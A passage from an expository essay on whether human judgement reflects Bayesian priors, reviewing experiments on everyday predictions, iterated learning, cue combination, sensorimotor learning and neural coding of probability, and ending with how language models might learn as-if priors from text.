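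People's underlying probabilities are also hard to infer from the ones they state. With b = 1, an average answer of 30% to "A and B" could come from an underlying probability of 25% and eight samples, or from about 17% and three samples. Rounding makes the inference harder, and about 55% of the answers in Costello and Watts's experiments were rounded to the nearest five. Asking the same question many times would help, provided people didn't just remember their earlier answers.

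These experiments show even less about priors in the ordinary sense. The b in the Bayesian sampler is a prior about what a probability might be, and it is the same for frost and elections, so it doesn't represent what someone expects of the weather before seeing the sky. Costello and Watts stress that their results don't show that people follow Bayes' rule, and the experiments on base rates show that people often don't follow it when a problem gives them the relevant numbers.

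A stronger test is to study people who should have better samples or more of them. Researchers on the University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project asked poker novices, occasional players and experts about the probabilities of poker hands. The more accurate groups were also more coherent, as were the more accurate individuals. We would expect this if accuracy and coherence both improve with the number of samples, though experts may also have memorised some of the probabilities.

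A system built to answer as people do could use the formula (1 − 2d)p + d to imitate average answers about the weather with little computation, and could draw a few samples to add realistic variation. Neither method would reproduce the doctors' 95% or the preference for the violinist who gives music lessons. Reproducing those answers would require a model of what each question brings to mind, which is one reason researchers have put the same kinds of question to language models. People's first answers can also conflict with their considered ones. One participant, choosing between bets on a single event and on a combination that included it, knew that the single event was always the better bet, but added that "sometimes I'm really drawn to the double one, and it's hard to resist".

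## Experiments that infer priors from predictions and learning

The Harvard doctors were given a base rate and mostly ignored it. People may do better with base rates they have learned from experience, especially if nobody asks them for a probability. Some psychologists therefore ask for a prediction, such as how long a film will last, and work out which prior would lead a Bayesian reasoner to make it. These experiments provide some of the best evidence that people have approximate priors. They have also led to a long dispute about whether a researcher could find a prior to match any behaviour.

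### Predicting a total from a part

*Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) reported predictions by 350 undergraduates. Each student answered one question on each of five topics. The questions included the total wait for a caller who has been on hold for three minutes, and the total baking time for a cake that has been in the oven for 35 minutes. The researchers varied the starting amount, such as the three minutes on hold, from student to student, and asked for intuitions instead of complicated calculations.

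A Bayesian reasoner needs a prior for the total, T, and a likelihood for the amount so far, t. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that we are equally likely to come across something at any point in its course, which makes the likelihood 1/T for any t up to T. This favours smaller totals. If a friend is 30 minutes into a film, the likelihood is twice as high for a 90-minute film as for a three-hour one. The reasoner then predicts the median of the posterior, so the true total is equally likely to be above or below the prediction.

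The best prediction depends on the shape of the prior. Excluding infant deaths, life spans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. A good prediction of a man's life span is therefore about 75 years if he is now 18, 39 or 51, several years more than his current age if he is 75, and hardly more than his current age if he is 96.

Film takings roughly follow a *power law*, in which most films earn little and a few earn a fortune. The prior probability of a total T is proportional to T^(−g), where a larger g makes huge totals rarer. The prediction rule follows in three steps:

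1. Multiplying the prior, T^(−g), by the likelihood, 1/T, gives a posterior proportional to T^(−(g+1)) for totals of at least t.
2. Adding up this posterior over all totals above some value x gives a probability of (t/x)^g that the true total exceeds x.
3. The median is the x that makes this probability one half, which is x = t × 2^(1/g).

The best prediction is therefore always the same multiple of the amount so far. For real films the multiple is about 1.5, which corresponds to a g of about 1.7. A film that has taken $40 million should reach about $60 million, and one that has taken $6 million about $9 million. The same rule would be absurd for life spans, since it would predict that a 10-year-old will die at 15 and a 75-year-old will live to 112.

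Some other topics roughly follow an *Erlang distribution*, which rises to a peak and then tails off. The best prediction is then the amount so far plus a constant of about 0.69b, where b sets the scale of the distribution.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum looked up the true distributions and compared the best predictions with the students' median answers.

| Topic | Data on true totals | Shape | Students' median predictions |
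|---|---|---|---|
| Life spans | A complete life table | Bell curve | Close to the best ones |
| Film running times | 233 films | Bell curve | Close |
| Film takings | 5,302 films | Power law | Close |
| Poem lengths | 1,000 poems | Power law | Close |
| Terms in the US House of Representatives | 2,150 members | Erlang | Close |
| Cake baking times | 619 recipes | Irregular | Close |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 126 pharaohs | Erlang | Too high |
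| Waiting times on hold | None | Disputed | No true distribution to compare |

They also asked about marriages, but the median was useless because 52% of the students answered that the marriage would last "forever". That is roughly the share of marriages that don't end in divorce.

For the topics with close predictions, the researchers adjusted nothing to fit the students' answers. The students also changed how they predicted from topic to topic, to suit each topic's distribution. Neither a single rule of thumb, such as "add half again", nor a single all-purpose prior can explain this.

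The students knew little about the reigns of pharaohs, and their predictions were too long. The true distribution has a b of 9.34, so the best prediction adds about 6.5 years to the time a pharaoh has already ruled. A pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years should therefore rule for about 17.5 in total. When the researchers asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, the median answer was 30 years, which implies a b of 17.9 and adds about 12.4 years. Predictions based on that answer closely matched the first group's. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students thought of modern monarchs and didn't allow enough for shorter lives in ancient Egypt.

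Experts disagree about how waiting times are distributed, so the researchers inferred the prior from people's answers instead. They tried bell-curve, power-law and Erlang priors, and a power law with a g of 2.43 fitted the answers best. Under this prior, the predicted total wait is 1.33 times the wait so far, so a caller who has been on hold for three minutes expects to wait four in total.

### Whether two remembered examples are enough

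Each student made only one prediction per topic, so the results describe groups, and a group can be accurate even when its members are not. In 1906, for example, Francis Galton collected visitors' guesses of the weight of an ox at an English livestock show. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

*Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, 2008), a reply that reuses the original paper's title, proposed that each student remembers just two examples. Suppose a student remembers one man who died at 70 and another who died at 89. The student predicts that a man of 39 will die at 70, the smaller number. For a man of 83, the student ignores the example of 70 and answers 89. Neither example helps with a man of 96, so the student adds 30% to his age and answers 125.

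Mozer and colleagues simulated groups of such people, drawing the remembered examples from the distributions that Griffiths and Tenenbaum had used. Their model came closer than the Bayesian one to the students' median answers on six of the eight topics. For baking times, its error on a standardised scale was 0.15, compared with 0.38 for the Bayesian model. If a hundred students each remember two poems, their answers together draw on two hundred poems, even though each student knows little about how long poems are.

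The model predicted life spans poorly because it produced answers like 125. Mozer and colleagues point out that lowering the added amount from 30% to 3% fixes this, and that people know hardly anyone lives that long. But the model was supposed to work without that kind of knowledge. Its predictions also get worse as people learn more. Someone who remembered the life spans of a thousand men would nearly always know of one who died soon after the age in question, and so would predict that almost any man they were asked about would die soon.

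Still, the reply showed that accurate medians are weak evidence about what any one person knows. The journal version, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, adds that the amount of variation in the students' predictions fits each student remembering two examples better than it fits each knowing the true distribution. Settling the matter required many predictions from the same person.

### How iterated learning exposes a prior

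Iterated learning provides a way to do this. In its original form, a line of people learn from one another, and each sees only what the previous person produced. Suppose they have to decide whether a bus is reliable, which means on time on 80% of mornings, or unreliable, which means on time on only 20%. Everyone starts with a prior of 20% for "reliable". Each learner then goes through the same steps:

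1. The learner sees whether the bus was on time on one morning.
2. Bayes' rule gives a posterior for "reliable" of 50% if the bus was on time and about 6% if it was late.
3. The learner picks one of the two hypotheses at random, with those probabilities.
4. The learner makes up a new morning that fits the chosen hypothesis, so a learner who picked "reliable" makes the bus on time with a probability of 80%.
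5. The next learner sees this made-up morning and nothing else.

If the first morning comes from a reliable bus, the first learner has a 41% chance of picking "reliable". For the next three learners, the chance is 26%, 21% and 20%. If the first morning comes from an unreliable bus, the chances are 15%, 19% and then about 20%. Whichever bus the first morning came from, the learners soon pick "reliable" with the probability their prior gives it.

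An example with 100 such lines shows why the chain stays there. Suppose 20 learners have just picked "reliable" and 80 have picked "unreliable". The 20 produce 16 punctual mornings and 4 late ones, and the 80 produce 16 punctual mornings and 64 late ones. On average, 16 of the 32 learners who see a punctual morning pick "reliable", as do 4 of the 68 who see a late one, so the total is again 20. With any other starting mixture, the made-up mornings differ from what the prior leads learners to expect, and their inferences move the mixture back towards the prior.

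Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that this holds for hypotheses and data of any kind, as long as the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. The proof assumes that the learners all have the same prior. If they don't, the chain settles on a compromise that may not be anyone's prior. The proof also assumes that the learners know how the data arise, which here means knowing the 80% and 20% rates and that the mornings aren't specially selected. Finally, it assumes that they choose hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If the learners in this example always picked the more probable hypothesis, and tossed a coin when the two were equal, they would end up picking "reliable" only 14% of the time.

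Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, describe an experiment they published in 2007. In it, 288 students in Louisiana saw horizontal bars of different widths and had to set the height of a vertical bar to match a hidden rule. Each student practised on 50 bars, seeing the correct height after each one, and then set the heights for another 50 bars, half of them new, without feedback. These answers became the "correct" heights for the next student. The students did not know that the heights came from another student.

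The experiment used 32 chains of nine students. The first student was taught that height rises with width in eight chains, that it falls with width in eight, and that it follows a U-shaped rule in eight. In the other eight, the researchers paired the bars' widths and heights at random. By the end, 28 chains had settled on a straight line on which height rises with width, three had settled on a falling line, and one had not settled. Even most of the chains that began with random pairs reached the rising line within a few students.

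This is good evidence of an inductive bias towards rising straight lines. It is compatible with a prior that favours the rising line and gives some probability to the falling one, but 32 lines are too few to estimate those probabilities. Tired students may also have drifted towards the rising line simply because it is the easiest answer. In that case, people would have a bias without the definite strength that makes it a prior.

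Researchers have since used the same kind of procedure to elicit priors from GPT-4. With people, the procedure's main advantage is that one person can also serve as every learner in the chain.

### Testing individuals

Lewandowsky and colleagues used such chains to compare the Bayesian model with the two-example model. They asked 35 people in Australia and Louisiana about eight of the original topics, 20 times each. After each prediction, the computer picked a random number between zero and the person's answer and used it as the starting amount the next time that topic came up. If someone predicted that a man would live to 80, the next man they were asked about might be 23 or 61. The topics came in a mixed order.

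Under the two-example model, a person who remembers men who died at 70 and 89 will keep answering 70 once they have given that answer, because every later man they are asked about is 70 or younger. A Bayesian reasoner's answers would still depend on the starting amount. Lewandowsky and colleagues therefore plotted each person's last ten predictions for a topic against the starting amounts and measured the slope, which should be at or near zero under the two-example model.

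| Topic | Average slope | People out of 35 without an upward slope |
|---|---|---|
| Film takings | 0.86 | 1 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 0.82 | 3 |
| Poem lengths | 0.65 | 3 |
| Life spans | 0.22 | 9 |
| Cake baking times | 0.22 | 5 |
| Film running times | 0.13 | 16 |

All the average slopes were reliably above zero. The low slopes for life spans and running times are expected, because with a bell-curve prior the best prediction barely changes until the starting amount approaches the mean.

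The chains settled within four rounds, as far as the researchers could detect. Compared with the answers from the last ten rounds, the Bayesian model's predictions had an average error of 11 and the two-example model's had an average error of 30, although the two-example model was slightly better for poems and life spans. The answers are also evidence against the tiredness explanation, because people settled on a different distribution for each topic, whereas tired people would drift towards the same easy answer on every topic.

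People's predictions don't match the Bayesian model perfectly. A power-law prior for film takings implies a line through zero with a slope of about 1.5, but people's average line started at about $44 million and had a slope of 0.86. Real takings don't follow a power law exactly, which may explain part of the difference. The answers about films and pharaohs also had the wrong spread. So people do know these distributions, but only roughly.

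This rules out the model in which each person relies on the same two examples every time. It also counts against any model with a small, fixed set of examples, since a person with such a set could give only a few different answers. Two accounts are still possible. In the first, people know the distribution for each topic and draw an answer from the posterior. In the second, they have a large store of examples and recall a few new ones for each question. They ignore any that are too small and choose among the rest with probability proportional to 1/T. For instance, someone who is 50 minutes into a film and recalls films of 90 and 180 minutes would choose 90 two times out of three.

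Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between these accounts if the store is reasonably large. The second account is a version of the sampling account. If it is correct, Mozer and colleagues were partly right, since a person may use only two or three examples at a time. On either account, the person has something that functions as a prior, even if it is only a collection of memories.

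### Whether a prior can fit any behaviour

Inferring a prior from a prediction requires assumptions about the rest of the person's reasoning. Suppose callers tend to wonder how long they will wait only once they get impatient, so that the likelihood rises in proportion to the time already spent. A caller with this likelihood and a g of 1.43 will make the same predictions as a caller with the original likelihood and a g of 2.43, because both predict a total wait of 1.33 times the wait so far. Their priors are very different, however. If every wait lasts at least a minute, a g of 2.43 implies that about 4% of waits last more than ten minutes, and a g of 1.43 implies that 37% do.

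The prediction also depends on how a person turns the posterior into an answer. With a g of 2.43 and the original likelihood, a caller who has waited three minutes would predict a total wait of four minutes by giving the median, 5.1 by giving the mean and three by giving the most probable value. A researcher who is free to choose the prior, the likelihood and the type of answer can match almost any prediction.

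Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made this complaint in 2012, when they accused Bayesian psychologists of telling "just so" stories. Matt Jones and Bradley Love had already objected in 2011 to what they called Bayesian fundamentalism, in which researchers explain behaviour by the structure of the environment and give little attention to how the mind works.

Other critics re-examined the predictions about poems and films. In the poem question, a friend reads out her favourite line, which is, for example, line 5. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in a poem. But the critics found that most of the favourite passages in an online collection were first or last lines, with last lines about twice as common. They also pointed out that films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days, so nobody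 ever heard that it had made $10 million so far. At any moment, most films in cinemas have already earned most of what they will earn, so adding 50% gives too high a prediction.

The same critics objected to how the original graphs showed the results. A man of 83 has already lived 83 years, so any sensible prediction of his total life span will look fairly accurate. When the critics instead plotted how many lines of the poem were left, the gaps between the students' answers and the best predictions were easy to see.

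In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis by distinguishing Bayesian models from the Bayesian framework. A model makes specific claims about a task, such as that people have a particular prior for waiting times, and evidence can refute it. A framework is a set of tools for building models and can only be more or less productive, which they say is equally true of the germ theory of disease and of rival approaches in psychology. They accept that Bayesian models have many adjustable parts but deny that they have more than other models do. These parts are also easier to see in a Bayesian model, because its author has to write down the prior and the likelihood.

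They agree that a claim of optimality needs strict limits on what a researcher may assume, and say that the 2006 study met this standard by taking its priors from real data. This is a good defence of the priors for life spans and film takings, but not of the prior for waiting times, which the researchers chose to fit the answers. It also doesn't defend the likelihood, which the researchers assumed for every topic and the critics showed to be wrong for at least two.

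Griffiths and colleagues, who defend Bayesian models, say the models usually describe a problem people face and its ideal solution, without implying that people calculate that solution. They compare this to aerodynamics, which explains what a bird's wing must achieve without describing its muscles and bones. They doubt that anyone believes the mind stores priors as distributions and multiplies them by likelihoods. On this view, a successful prediction experiment is evidence that people predict as if they had a particular prior, but it doesn't show what mechanism produces the predictions.

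In 2017 Sean Tauber and colleagues recommended separating two uses of Bayesian models. Researchers testing whether people are optimal should take the prior from real-world data. Those describing what people expect can estimate it from people's answers, but then can't claim that the answers are optimal. Someone building an AI to reproduce human judgement has the second aim, and so wants the students' belief that pharaohs typically ruled for 30 years, even though the true figure is nearer 16.

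### Predicting one task from another

A fair test would measure a person's prior in one task and then use it, unchanged, to predict what the same person does in another. The callers with different priors give the same predictions about their own waits, but one should say that about 4 of 100 calls last more than ten minutes, and the other about 37. They should also accept different bets on the next call. If neither prior predicts these responses, the original fit only summarised the original answers.

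None of these experiments on everyday predictions measured a person's prior in one task and used it to predict that person's answers in another. The question about pharaohs came closest, because one group's estimates of a typical reign predicted another group's forecasts. But the researchers tried those estimates after the true distribution had failed to predict the forecasts, and they assumed that the prior had an Erlang shape.

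Researchers can also check the method by teaching people a prior and seeing whether the method recovers it. In *How memory biases affect information transmission*, Xu and Griffiths trained people to tell drawings of farmed fish from ocean fish by their width. The farmed fish averaged 3.66 cm wide for one group and 4.72 cm for another. Each person then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted a second fish to match it from memory. The next person in the chain saw the adjusted fish.

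A Bayesian who remembers a fish's width imperfectly will combine the memory with the prior. For example, someone who gives 80% of the weight to memory and 20% to a prior mean of 3.66 cm will remember a 5 cm fish as about 4.7 cm wide. The next person starts from 4.7 cm and remembers about 4.5 cm, and so on until the widths are close to the prior mean.

The first person in each chain produced fish averaging about 4.2 cm. After 18 people, the averages were 3.20 cm in the group trained on narrow fish and 3.68 cm in the group trained on wide fish. The difference was in the right direction but less than half as large as the difference in training, and both groups ended up below their training averages. The group trained on wide fish ended almost exactly at the narrow group's training average. A researcher who didn't know about the training would have concluded from the chain that the wide group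 expected fish of 3.7 cm, a centimetre less than the average they had trained on. Iterated learning can therefore show which of two groups expects larger things more reliably than it can measure what either group expects.

The critics who re-examined the poems also took a model of how people judge physical objects and applied it to a new task. People are good at judging whether a tower of blocks will fall, and their mistakes fit the theory that they know the laws of physics but see the blocks' positions imprecisely. The same laws govern a balance beam with weights on each side, so the model predicted that people would nearly always say correctly which side goes down. But children and many adults get this wrong, so they don't judge beams the way they judge towers. Often they count the weights and ignore how far each one is from the middle.

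Such a failure could mean that people have no general knowledge of this kind, or that they build a new mental model for each problem and leave out things that matter. Some recent AI systems build a new probabilistic model for each question. If people do the same, the AI's developers would have to predict which features of a problem people include before any measured prior would be useful.

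## Evidence from perception, movement and the brain

To infer a prior from people's predictions about poems or phone calls, a researcher has to assume a likelihood, and critics can always suggest a different one. Experiments on perception largely avoid this problem because the experimenter can control the uncertainty by blurring a picture, measure how precisely a person sees it, and decide how often each event happens. These measurements limit what a Bayesian model can predict. Realists, who think people really have approximate probability functions and priors, therefore find some of their best evidence in these experiments.

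### Combining sight and touch

When you pick up a cup, you both see and feel how wide it is. The two senses rarely agree exactly, because each makes small random errors. If these errors are independent and follow bell curves, the most precise estimate is an average in which each sense's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation, σ):

weight of sight = (1/σ²_sight) / (1/σ²_sight + 1/σ²_touch)

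Suppose sight has a standard deviation of 1 mm and touch has one of 2 mm. The variances are 1 and 4, so their inverses are 1 and 0.25, which give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If a ridge looks 56 mm tall and feels 51 mm tall, the best estimate is 0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 51 = 55 mm. Its variance is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, so its standard deviation is about 0.89 mm, compared with 1 mm for sight alone and about 1.12 mm if the two were weighted equally.

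Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people follow this rule. Four people judged which of two ridges was taller by sight, touch or both. They saw the ridges as three-dimensional patterns of dots in a mirror that hid their hand, and felt them through devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. The researchers made sight less reliable by shifting the dots randomly in depth.

The researchers first measured, for each sense separately, the smallest difference in height that people could judge correctly 84% of the time. For ridges about 55 mm tall, this difference was about 4.7 mm by touch. By sight it was about 2.2 mm with no noise and 11 mm with the most noise. According to the formula, the weight given to sight should therefore fall from about 0.82 to about 0.15 as the noise increases.

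In the main experiment, the computer secretly made one ridge look up to 6 mm taller or shorter than it felt. If a ridge that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall seems as tall as an ordinary ridge of 56.8 mm, sight must have a weight of 0.8. The weights Ernst and Banks measured this way were close to the predicted ones. People using both senses were also about as precise as the rule predicts.

The amount of noise changed randomly from trial to trial and each ridge was present for only a second, so people must have adjusted the weights within that second. They also got no feedback, so they couldn't have learned the weights from their mistakes during the experiment. This is strong evidence that perception takes account of its own uncertainty. It isn't evidence of an informative prior, because the formula gives every height the same probability beforehand.

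### Learning a prior for the position of a hand

In *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004), Körding and Daniel Wolpert (not the Wolpert who proved the no-free-lunch theorems) described an experiment in which they set the prior themselves. Ten people reached for a target without seeing their finger. A cursor represented the finger, but the computer shifted it to the right by a different amount on each reach. These shifts followed a bell curve with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm.

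Halfway through a reach, the cursor flashed for a tenth of a second as either a clear dot or one of two clouds of dots, one more spread out than the other. On some trials it didn't appear. After 1,000 practice trials, people pointed an average of 0.97 cm to the left of the target when there was no flash. They had therefore learned the average shift, although none of them reported noticing a shift.

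A Bayesian would treat the prior like another cue and weight it by the inverse of its variance. When the flash suggests a shift of 2 cm, the estimate should therefore lie between 2 cm and the prior's mean of 1 cm, and get closer to 1 cm as the flash gets blurrier. The table gives the estimates implied by the visual uncertainty that Körding and Wolpert inferred from people's movements.

| Flash | Average visual uncertainty (standard deviation) | Bayesian estimate when the shift looks like 2 cm |
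|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.36 cm | 1.66 cm |
| Blurred | 0.67 cm | 1.36 cm |
| Very blurred | 0.80 cm | 1.28 cm |
| None | Unlimited | 1.00 cm |

The experiment also tested two simpler strategies. People might have trusted the flash completely, in which case blur would have made their movements more variable but not changed the average. Or they might have learned a fixed response to each flash position, without any prior. People saw where the cursor ended up only on trials with a clear flash, so they could learn a fixed response only from those trials. If they had, they would have made the same correction on blurred trials.

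People relied more on the average shift when the blur increased, as the Bayesian model predicts. This resembles the heavy-umbrella test, except that the reliability of the evidence changed instead of the stakes. People adapted even though they could not see their errors. Hewitson, Sowman and Kaplan (2018) replicated the main behavioural findings.

Körding and Wolpert also taught six other people a prior with two peaks 4 cm apart. In a model fitted to their movements, the peaks were 4.8 cm apart on average, so people seemed to learn more than a single mean. But this experiment is weaker evidence that they had a prior, because it always used the same amount of blur and showed the final error on every trial, so people could have learned a fixed response to each position.

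The main experiment also couldn't prove that people's movements were optimal. Körding and Wolpert acknowledge that this would require a direct measure of visual uncertainty, before people combine what they see with a prior. They couldn't get one because even a beginner already expects some shifts more than others. Turnham, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Inferring Visuomotor Priors for Sensorimotor Learning*, developed a way to estimate these existing expectations about how the seen and actual positions of the hand are related.

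### How neurons could carry a distribution

If people weight evidence by its reliability, something in the brain must vary with that reliability. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, a review by supporters of rival theories, sets a stricter standard for representing probabilities. A scientist must be able to translate the neurons' activity into a probability distribution, and the brain must then use that activity in a way that fits the rules of probability. Without the second requirement, even the retina would count as representing probabilities, since a scientist can always apply Bayes' rule to its signals.

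One proposal is that a group of neurons encodes the numbers that define a distribution. Two numbers are enough to define a bell curve: the inverse of the variance, and the mean divided by the variance. In the example of the ridge, these are 1 and 56 for sight, and 0.25 and 12.75 for touch. Adding them gives 1.25 and 68.75, which define a bell curve with a mean of 55 and a variance of 0.8, the best combination of the two senses. If firing rates encode these numbers, other neurons can combine the senses just by adding the signals they receive. Researchers call this kind of encoding a *probabilistic population code*.

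In such a code, stronger activity means greater certainty. Combining evidence is easy, but averaging over unknowns that aren't themselves being judged is harder. To judge an object's height when its distance is uncertain, for example, the brain has to average over the possible distances. This would require neurons to multiply and divide signals, which is biologically plausible according to the review. In a related proposal, firing rates encode averages over the distribution, which makes this averaging easy but combining evidence harder.

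The other main proposal is that neurons sample. At each moment their activity represents one possible height, and over time these heights follow the distribution. With both senses, the samples would mostly lie between 54 and 56 mm. With touch alone, they would be centred on 51 mm and spread more than twice as widely. The variation in activity that looks like noise would then carry the information about uncertainty. This proposal resembles the sampling account of stated probabilities, but either could be true without the other. For example, a person could imagine a few rainy days one after another even if their neurons encoded each imagined day with a population code.

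### What recordings show

A neuron in the first visual area of the cortex responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle. Increasing an image's contrast makes the angle clearer, so if these neurons sampled possible angles, higher contrast should narrow the range of angles to which each one responds. In recordings, the range stays about the same and the responses become stronger, which seems to support a population code.

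However, this conclusion depends on what the neurons represent. If they sample whether small patches of pattern are present in the image, rather than angles, sampling predicts roughly what the recordings show. Sabyasachi Shivkumar and colleagues found in 2018 that such a system looks like a population code to a researcher who assumes that it represents angles.

The variability of neurons hasn't settled the question either. The activity of neurons in the cortex becomes less variable when a stimulus appears, as one would expect if the neurons are sampling and the stimulus reduces uncertainty. But an unpublished analysis of an area that responds to motion found no extra variability when the motion was more ambiguous. Defenders of sampling can again reply that these neurons may represent something other than the direction or speed of motion.

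Recordings of activity in the dark come closest to measuring a prior in the brain. When there is nothing to see, the posterior is the same as the prior, so if neurons sample from the posterior, their activity in the dark should be samples from the prior. A well-calibrated prior also equals the average of the posteriors. For example, the person in the umbrella example gives rain a 30% chance before looking outside, 53% after seeing a dark sky and 11% after seeing a clear one. The sky is dark on 45% of mornings, so the posteriors average 30%. If neurons sample, then, their activity in the dark should have the same distribution as their activity across ordinary scenes.

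In 2011 Pietro Berkes and colleagues reported that, as ferrets grew up, spontaneous activity in their visual cortex became more like the activity evoked by natural scenes. We would expect this if the animals were learning a prior from what they saw. Population codes don't predict such a match, though some networks that use them produce similar activity. Later work questions the result.

Balázs Ujfalussy and Gergő Orbán compared the proposals directly in 2022, using recordings from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation. As a rat moves, cells there fire in sequences that correspond to places it has been and places it may go next, and its location becomes less certain further into the future. The researchers concluded that the cells sampled possible paths. According to the review, the test was direct but assumed that these cells represent location, when there is evidence that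 they represent something more general.

Neural recordings can also show whether the brain uses its uncertainty. In a 2020 study, Edgar Walker and colleagues used monkeys' neural activity to estimate how uncertain they were about an image on each trial. The estimates predicted how the monkeys changed their decisions. The review counts this as evidence that the brain represents posteriors, but not as evidence for any particular neural code.

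In all these comparisons, each prediction depends on both the code and the model of the world that the brain is supposed to have, so when a prediction fails, a researcher can keep the code and change the model. The codes are also hard to separate mathematically, since averaging samples can produce one of the other codes. More importantly for a sceptic, the review assumes that some neurons' activity can be interpreted as a probabilistic belief, so its comparison of codes can't show that the brain represents probabilities.

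### Where perception falls short

*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) sorts many results that don't fit the ideal into eight classes. In one experiment, 17 people judged which way a striped pattern was tilted, in four sessions each. They significantly favoured one answer in 57 of the 68 sessions. The average across people can still look unbiased, because some favour left and others right. The students' median predictions about films and life spans had the same problem.

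People also make too little use of base rates. If three patterns in four tilt left, a person should answer "right" only when what they see is more than three times as probable for a right tilt as for a left one. In most studies, people adjust their answers less than this, even when the experimenter tells them the probabilities before each trial. They adjust even less when correct answers of one kind earn more money.

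People also don't always combine cues as they did in Ernst and Banks's study. In several experiments they gave one sense too much weight, and in others they judged no better with two cues than with one. Rahnev and Denison suspect that researchers underreport such failures because they usually expect to find optimal behaviour. Children don't combine cues optimally until they are about ten.

A realist can explain many of these results. Someone who expects base rates to be roughly equal might start with a Beta(10, 10) prior. After seeing 15 left tilts in 20 trials, they would estimate the share of left tilts at 63%, not 75%, so they would adjust too little. People who judge each pattern to be similar to the last one may expect the world to stay much the same from moment to moment, as it usually does outside a laboratory.

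These explanations are plausible, but they are open to the earlier complaint that a researcher can find a prior to fit any behaviour. Rahnev and Denison list four things researchers can adjust: the likelihood, the prior, the costs of different errors, and the rule for choosing an answer. They recommend that researchers stop asking whether people are optimal and build models that explain behaviour across many tasks. This is good advice for AI builders too, because a system that reproduces human judgement has to overweight the same senses that people do.

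The catalogue shows that perception is not always optimal, but people can have approximate priors without being optimal. People who adjust to a base rate by half the right amount still have expectations that affect how they interpret evidence, though it is harder to establish whether those expectations are probabilities.

### Whether weighting by reliability requires probabilities

The philosopher Ned Block argues that perception can work as Bayesian models describe without representing probabilities. A system can respond to how reliable its evidence is without representing that reliability. Some neurons that respond most to vertical motion also respond to horizontal motion, but vertical motion seen in good conditions doesn't look at all horizontal. Block thinks this is hard to explain if we perceive a whole probability distribution.

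Ernst and Banks themselves describe a mechanism that would work without calculating any variances. Suppose three visual neurons respond most strongly to heights of 52, 54 and 56 mm respectively, and three touch neurons do the same. A ridge looks 56 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall. With a clear view, the visual neurons respond with strengths 1, 4 and 16, and the touch neurons with strengths 6, 4 and 2. Multiplying each pair gives 6, 16 and 32. The largest product is for 56 mm, so the ridge seems 56 mm tall. If noise flattens the visual responses to 3, 4 and 5, the products are 18, 16 and 10, and the ridge seems 52 mm tall. The noise has shifted the estimate from the seen height to the felt height, without any step that calculates how reliable either sense is.

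A realist can answer that multiplying the responses for each height is exactly how Bayes' rule combines two independent likelihoods. On the review's definition, such responses may well represent probabilities, whether or not the system calculates a variance. As with Icard's sampling account, much of the disagreement is about what "represent" means.

Part of it can be tested, however. If the responses are probabilities, the brain should be able to use them for other purposes, such as judging how likely an answer is to be right. The results are mixed. Rahnev and Denison cite one study in which people's confidence was consistent with the posterior probability of being correct. In others, a simpler model described some or most participants better. In that model, confidence depends on how uncertain the evidence is, but not on the posterior probability. So Block's position may be right for some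 judgements, even if people weight their senses almost perfectly.

### From hand positions to politics and medicine

Even if people have a prior for where their hand is, they may not have one for who will win an election. The people in Körding and Wolpert's experiment practised one task 1,000 times, and the shift was a single number. A voter sees few national elections, and each differs from the last in many ways.

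The prior for the shift also seems to belong to the system that controls movement rather than to the person's beliefs. People corrected for a shift they didn't know about, and couldn't have said how likely a 2 cm shift was. Visual expectations can also persist when they conflict with what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after you have measured them. By contrast, a credence about politics or medicine ought to change when a person learns something relevant.

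Realists can reply that the brain may reuse the same methods for many purposes. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* notes that this would help it to generalise to new tasks, but treats it as an open question. The review cites some evidence for reuse from a 2013 study by Neil Houlsby and colleagues, who inferred each person's prior for faces from judgements of which faces looked familiar, and used it to predict which of several faces the same person would pick as the odd one out. Priors inferred from the odd-one-out choices also predicted the familiarity judgements. The experiments on everyday predictions lacked this kind of test, though the study only links two tasks about faces.

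Perceptual judgements and stated probabilities also share some errors. In both, people tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, and they are often overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones. These similarities suggest a shared process, but different processes can produce similar errors, as the rival explanations of conservatism show.

The Harvard doctors ignored a base rate almost entirely, while people in perceptual experiments usually make some use of one. This may be partly because the doctors read their base rate in a sentence. A doctor who has examined thousands of patients with coughs may have learned roughly how often a cough means pneumonia, much as people learned the hidden shift of the cursor, and still misuse the figure "one in 1,000" in a written problem. If so, someone building an AI to reproduce that doctor's diagnoses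 should infer the prior from past diagnoses, but would need different data to predict the doctor's answers to written problems.

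## How language models' probability judgements compare with people's

A doctor learns how common pneumonia is partly by examining patients. A *language model*, a computer system that learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, can learn this only from what people have written. Nobody programs a prior into it. If its probability judgements still resemble people's, people's writing may contain enough information about their expectations for another system to learn them, or the model may just repeat common answers. Language models are a useful test case if we can tell these possibilities apart.

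Learning to predict can make a network act as if it had a prior. Suppose engineers train a network on millions of records of coin tosses, each from a different coin, and the coins' rates of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Among the records that begin with three heads, the fourth toss is heads 80% of the time. To predict well, the network must output 80% after three heads, the same figure that the learner who started with Beta(1, 1) reached after three punctual buses. If most of the coins had been fair, the best prediction would have been closer to 50%, so the network's apparent prior comes from its training data. But a table that listed every sequence of tosses with the right percentage would give the same predictions, so this is only an as-if prior.

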